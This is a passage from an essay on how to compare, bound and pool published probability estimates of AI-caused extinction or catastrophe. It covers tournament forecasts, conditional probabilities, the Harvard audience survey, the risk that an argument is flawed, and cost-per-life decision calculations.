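So far the five forecasters have all been answering the same question. But similar numbers also appear in published estimates of quite different events.

| Estimate | Who gave it | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2030 |
| 0.4% | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| 3% | Metaculus users, 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 |
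| 10% | Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, if AI progress is rapid |
| 50% | Geoffrey Irving | Extinction from AI, with no deadline |

One person could give all five answers without contradicting herself, so the differences between them need not reflect a disagreement that averaging could resolve. For example, she might think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone this decade, unlikely to do so this century and quite likely to do so eventually.

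The mean is still 12.7 per cent, but it is not the probability of extinction or catastrophe by any date. If the fourth estimate were unconditional, the mean would be the chance that an event picked at random from the list will happen, which is not a useful quantity. The median and the geometric mean of odds would not help, because they also don't give the probability of any particular event. Adding a sixth estimate for a milder disaster would raise the mean even if nobody had become more worried.

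### When one event includes another

Some estimates with different definitions can be compared using logic alone. If every case of one event is also a case of another, the first cannot be more likely than the second. For example, extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100.

The tournament counts the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe, and a fall from eight billion people to fewer than 5,000 by 2100 would have to include one. If only a tenth of the population died in every five-year period from 2022 to 2100, and nobody was born, about 1.5 billion people would still be left. Every consistent forecaster must therefore give extinction from AI a probability no higher than catastrophe from AI, so a group's median for extinction can't be higher than its median for catastrophe.

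Such bounds are most useful for finding real disagreements. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put the probability of catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2.13 per cent. Extinction is the narrower event, so the difference in definitions alone would make the experts' figure lower. Because their figure is higher, the definitions cannot explain the gap.

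Bounds also help with lists of separate risks. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophic outcome within five years, and a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers does. Adding the two could count the same catastrophe twice, because a race that led someone to release a dangerous system could fall under both. If the second risk never occurred without the first, the chance of at least one would be 21.5 per cent, and if they never occurred together, it would be 38.1 per cent. Tammet and colleagues explain that, for any two risks, the chance of at least one is never below the larger probability or above the sum of the two. A more precise figure requires knowing how much the risks overlap.

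### Estimating the missing step

To get an actual number for extinction from an estimate of catastrophe, one needs a link between them:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{catastrophe}).$$

The last term is the chance that a catastrophe, if one occurs, goes on to kill nearly everyone. All three terms need the same deadline, cause and assumptions about AI progress. The assumption of a constant yearly hazard is also a link of this kind, since it converts a risk over one period into a risk over another.

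Converting an estimate of catastrophe into an estimate of extinction adds uncertainty, because the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction is itself uncertain. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 20 per cent and thinks 5 to 50 per cent of catastrophes would end in extinction. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a 0.25 to 10 per cent chance of extinction. This range is a little too wide, since both quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they are independent and each is spread evenly around its middle on a logarithmic scale, the corresponding range is about 0.4 to 6 per cent. The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, compared with four times for the estimate of catastrophe.

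Published medians may not show what share of AI catastrophes forecasters thought would end in extinction, because the median answer to one question may come from a different person than the median answer to the other. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38 per cent for extinction and 2.13 per cent for catastrophe, and dividing the first by the second gives 18 per cent. The same calculation gives 25 per cent for the AI experts. An example with three invented forecasters shows how such a figure can mislead.

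| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.8% | 80% |
| Ben | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Chloe | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Median | 2% | 0.8% | 5% |

Dividing the medians gives 0.8 / 2 = 40 per cent, eight times the median of the forecasters' own conditional probabilities. The 2 per cent is Ben's estimate and the 0.8 per cent is Ana's, so the 40 per cent doesn't represent any forecaster's view. In the real tournament, the two groups of AI experts also differed slightly, since 30 answered the question about catastrophe and 29 answered the one about extinction.

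Means work better because their ratio is a conditional probability. The three forecasters' mean probabilities are 7.7 per cent for catastrophe and 0.6 per cent for extinction, which gives an 8 per cent probability of extinction given catastrophe. This is the figure implied by averaging their views, with more weight on those who think catastrophe more likely. Grilo's analysis shows that the individual answers are available for the tournament, so anyone can calculate each person's ratio directly.

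It is better still to ask forecasters how one event would change their estimate of another. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find earlier events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. They collected 75 questions and measured how informative each would be about extinction. When a forecaster states the risk both with and without an earlier event, nobody has to guess from medians how the two are related.

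If there is neither a bound nor a defensible link between the estimates, it is more honest to list them side by side, each with its event, deadline and conditions. This is less satisfying than a single number, but that number would refer to an event that nobody forecast.

### A Harvard audience and the AI researchers

Two estimates can look easy to compare when they come from nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people attending a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, their median answer for the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

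The figures differ tenfold, but so do at least four things about the surveys:

- **The people.** The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. About 180 people came, and the results cover the 89 who answered both before and after.
- **The wording.** Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The researchers were free to expect regulation.
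- **The answer format.** The audience picked one of seven ranges, and the researchers wrote down a number. The middle range, "roughly a coin flip", may have attracted people who were unsure.
- **The date.** More than two years of AI progress separate the surveys.

Kestin and Soares point out all four differences. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but we can put a bound on the effect of the wording. Suppose a member of the audience puts the risk at 50 per cent if companies are unimpeded, and the chance that they will be unimpeded at *q*. Her overall risk is then at least 50 per cent times *q*, even if regulation would remove the danger completely. An overall risk of 5 per cent would require *q* to be at most 10 per cent. Few people in early 2026 can have been at least 90 per cent confident that governments would step in, so the added assumption is unlikely to explain the gap by itself.

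The choice of average also affects the size of the gap. The audience's mean was 50.5 per cent and the researchers' was 16.2 per cent, a threefold difference instead of a tenfold one.

Another question in the same survey is easier to compare because three surveys used identical wording. Respondents said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Harvard audience, 93 per cent agreed before the talk, compared with 70 per cent of US voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording cannot explain these gaps, so they must come mainly from differences in the people and the date. The date probably doesn't explain the gap between voters and undergraduates, since agreement was lower in the later survey. For the risk question, researchers could separate the effects of the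 other differences by randomly giving half of one audience the version with the extra assumption and letting half of each group write in a number.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very low estimates raise another problem, which has nothing to do with averaging. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

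$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if so, the risk from a flawed argument alone is one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

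Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think mistakes are at least this common. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were checked as closely as those in the best journals. Another found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. In 1954 an American nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction.

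When applied to AI, the argument affects low estimates far more than middling ones. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and a 1 per cent risk of extinction in that case, the figure rises to about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent. The same correction would change an estimate of 3 per cent only to 2.98 per cent. Estimates close to 100 per cent are also sensitive to such errors. If someone puts doom at 99.9 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that their reasoning is flawed and doom is only 20 per cent likely in that case, the figure falls to 95.9 per cent, which makes survival about 40 times as likely as before.

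One objection is that this argument would cast doubt on every argument, since none is ever certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the chance that all of them fail. They praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for giving three separate reasons why it would not destroy the Earth with a black hole. If physicists were wrong about the first reason, that small black holes evaporate, the second would still hold, and if the second also failed, the third would remain.

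A more serious difficulty is that the risk given a flawed argument is itself a guess. The safety case for an earlier accelerator turned out to have a flaw after the machine had been running for five years, but the corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, so finding a flaw doesn't mean there is a danger. Superforecasters may also have allowed for their own mistakes, in which case the correction would count them twice. The formula shows that an estimate of one in a million needs a claim about how reliable the reasoning is, as well as the reasoning itself, but it does not show that the risk from AI is high.

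This also affects pooling. Raising the lowest of the five original numbers from 0.0001 to 0.01 per cent to allow for error increases the geometric mean of odds from 0.67 to 1.7 per cent, but barely changes the mean and the median.

### What should researchers report?

Grey and Segerie note that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom). The simplest improvement would be for everyone who publishes an estimate to state in full what they are estimating, which takes a sentence or two, although readers can still interpret the same sentence differently.

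Discussion between forecasters can catch some of these misreadings. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure in which experts make estimates alone and write down their reasons, discuss the points on which they differ most, and then revise their estimates privately before the numbers are combined. Saeri and colleagues also used several rounds, partly to remove disagreements that came from misunderstood definitions, but some confusion remained. They asked about harm to AI systems themselves, but their severity scale had no category for it, and several experts said that their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

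A second proposal is to publish results under alternative choices. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for influential models of AI progress, and also recommend that independent critics try to break the models' assumptions. The case for publishing alternatives is strong where a choice is partly arbitrary, like the weight exposure scores give to software that hasn't been built yet. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in their definitions of severity could move some risks across the 10 per cent line, so their headline of 18 risks out of 24 would be more informative alongside the counts for slightly different definitions. But publishing several results gives journalists and advocates more numbers to choose from. Researchers would reduce that danger if, before seeing the data, they marked one result as the main one and explained why.

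The third proposal is to ask the same question in several formats. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends answer options that let people express probabilities far below 1 per cent, and training in simulated worlds where such small probabilities can be checked. To give forecasters feedback within days instead of decades, it also proposes reciprocal scoring, which the tournament then used. Reciprocal scoring is a weaker idea, since a group can accurately predict a mistake its members share. Testing formats on random halves of a sample seems more valuable, but it requires more respondents, and experts on AI risk are few and busy. A survey that has room for only one extra version should probably vary the format for small probabilities, where the known effects of format are largest.

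### When does the spread change a decision?

Despite these problems, there is a good case for using rough pooled numbers. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend, and its budget will imply an estimate. A published number at least lets critics say what they would change. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that because the stakes are so high, even modest improvements in forecasts for the next one to five years could save a huge number of lives on average.

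The evidence that pooling forecasts works is weaker for extinction than for ordinary questions. In the tournament, the pooled short-term forecasts did only slightly better than assuming no change, and no better than extending past trends. But a decision may not need an accurate number, as a simple calculation can show.

Suppose the five original forecasts, from 0.0001 to 50 per cent, are all for extinction by 2100. A programme would reduce whatever risk there is by a hundredth, and the government will pay up to $10 million to save a life. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

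$$8 \text{ billion} \times p \times 0.01 = 80 \text{ million} \times p.$$

The table gives the cost per life for a $10 billion programme and for one that costs $10 trillion, perhaps because it slows the whole economy.

| Probability used | Expected lives saved | Cost per life, $10 billion programme | Cost per life, $10 trillion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest forecast, 0.0001% | 80 | $125 million | $125 billion |
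| Geometric mean of odds, 0.67% | 530,000 | $19,000 | $19 million |
| Median, 3% | 2.4 million | $4,200 | $4.2 million |
| Mean, 12.7% | 10 million | $990 | $990,000 |

The cheaper programme is worthwhile at any probability above 0.00125 per cent. All three pooling rules lead to the same decision, as do the estimates of four of the five forecasters, so the choice of rule doesn't matter. The expensive programme needs a probability above 1.25 per cent, and the decision on it depends on the rule. It is worthwhile under the mean and the median, but not under the geometric mean of odds.

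The mean is the most defensible choice for this kind of calculation. Expected lives saved rise in proportion to the probability, so using the mean gives the same result as calculating the benefit for each of the five forecasters and averaging the results. But it makes the decision depend on how much weight one gives the forecaster who said 50 per cent. A weight of 2.5 per cent on that forecast would justify the expensive programme even if the other forecasts contributed nothing. A government that thinks this forecaster has less than a 1 in 40 chance of being right, and that the other forecasts are also too high, could reasonably decline.

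The calculation also depends on the assumption that the programme reduces the risk by a hundredth. If it reduced the risk by only a thousandth, every cost per life would be ten times as high, and the median would no longer favour the expensive version. Sarma and colleagues note that a government that knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether its policy would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters how the outlook would differ under particular policies. For the expensive programme, those forecasts would be as useful as a better estimate of the risk.

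Experts and superforecasters in the tournament agreed on a decision despite giving very different probabilities. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different risks to humanity. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. They agreed less about how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, and after the tournament the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear war.

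For the five forecasts, using the mean instead of the geometric mean of odds multiplies the result by 19 and adds 12 percentage points. In the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, the same choice multiplies the yearly risk by 22 but adds only 0.11 points. Leaving out an estimate of zero, instead of replacing it with one in a trillion, multiplies the geometric mean of odds by 135 and adds 5.7 points. Allowing for a 1 per cent chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed, and a 1 per cent risk if it is, multiplies an estimate of one in a million by about 100 and adds 0.01 points.
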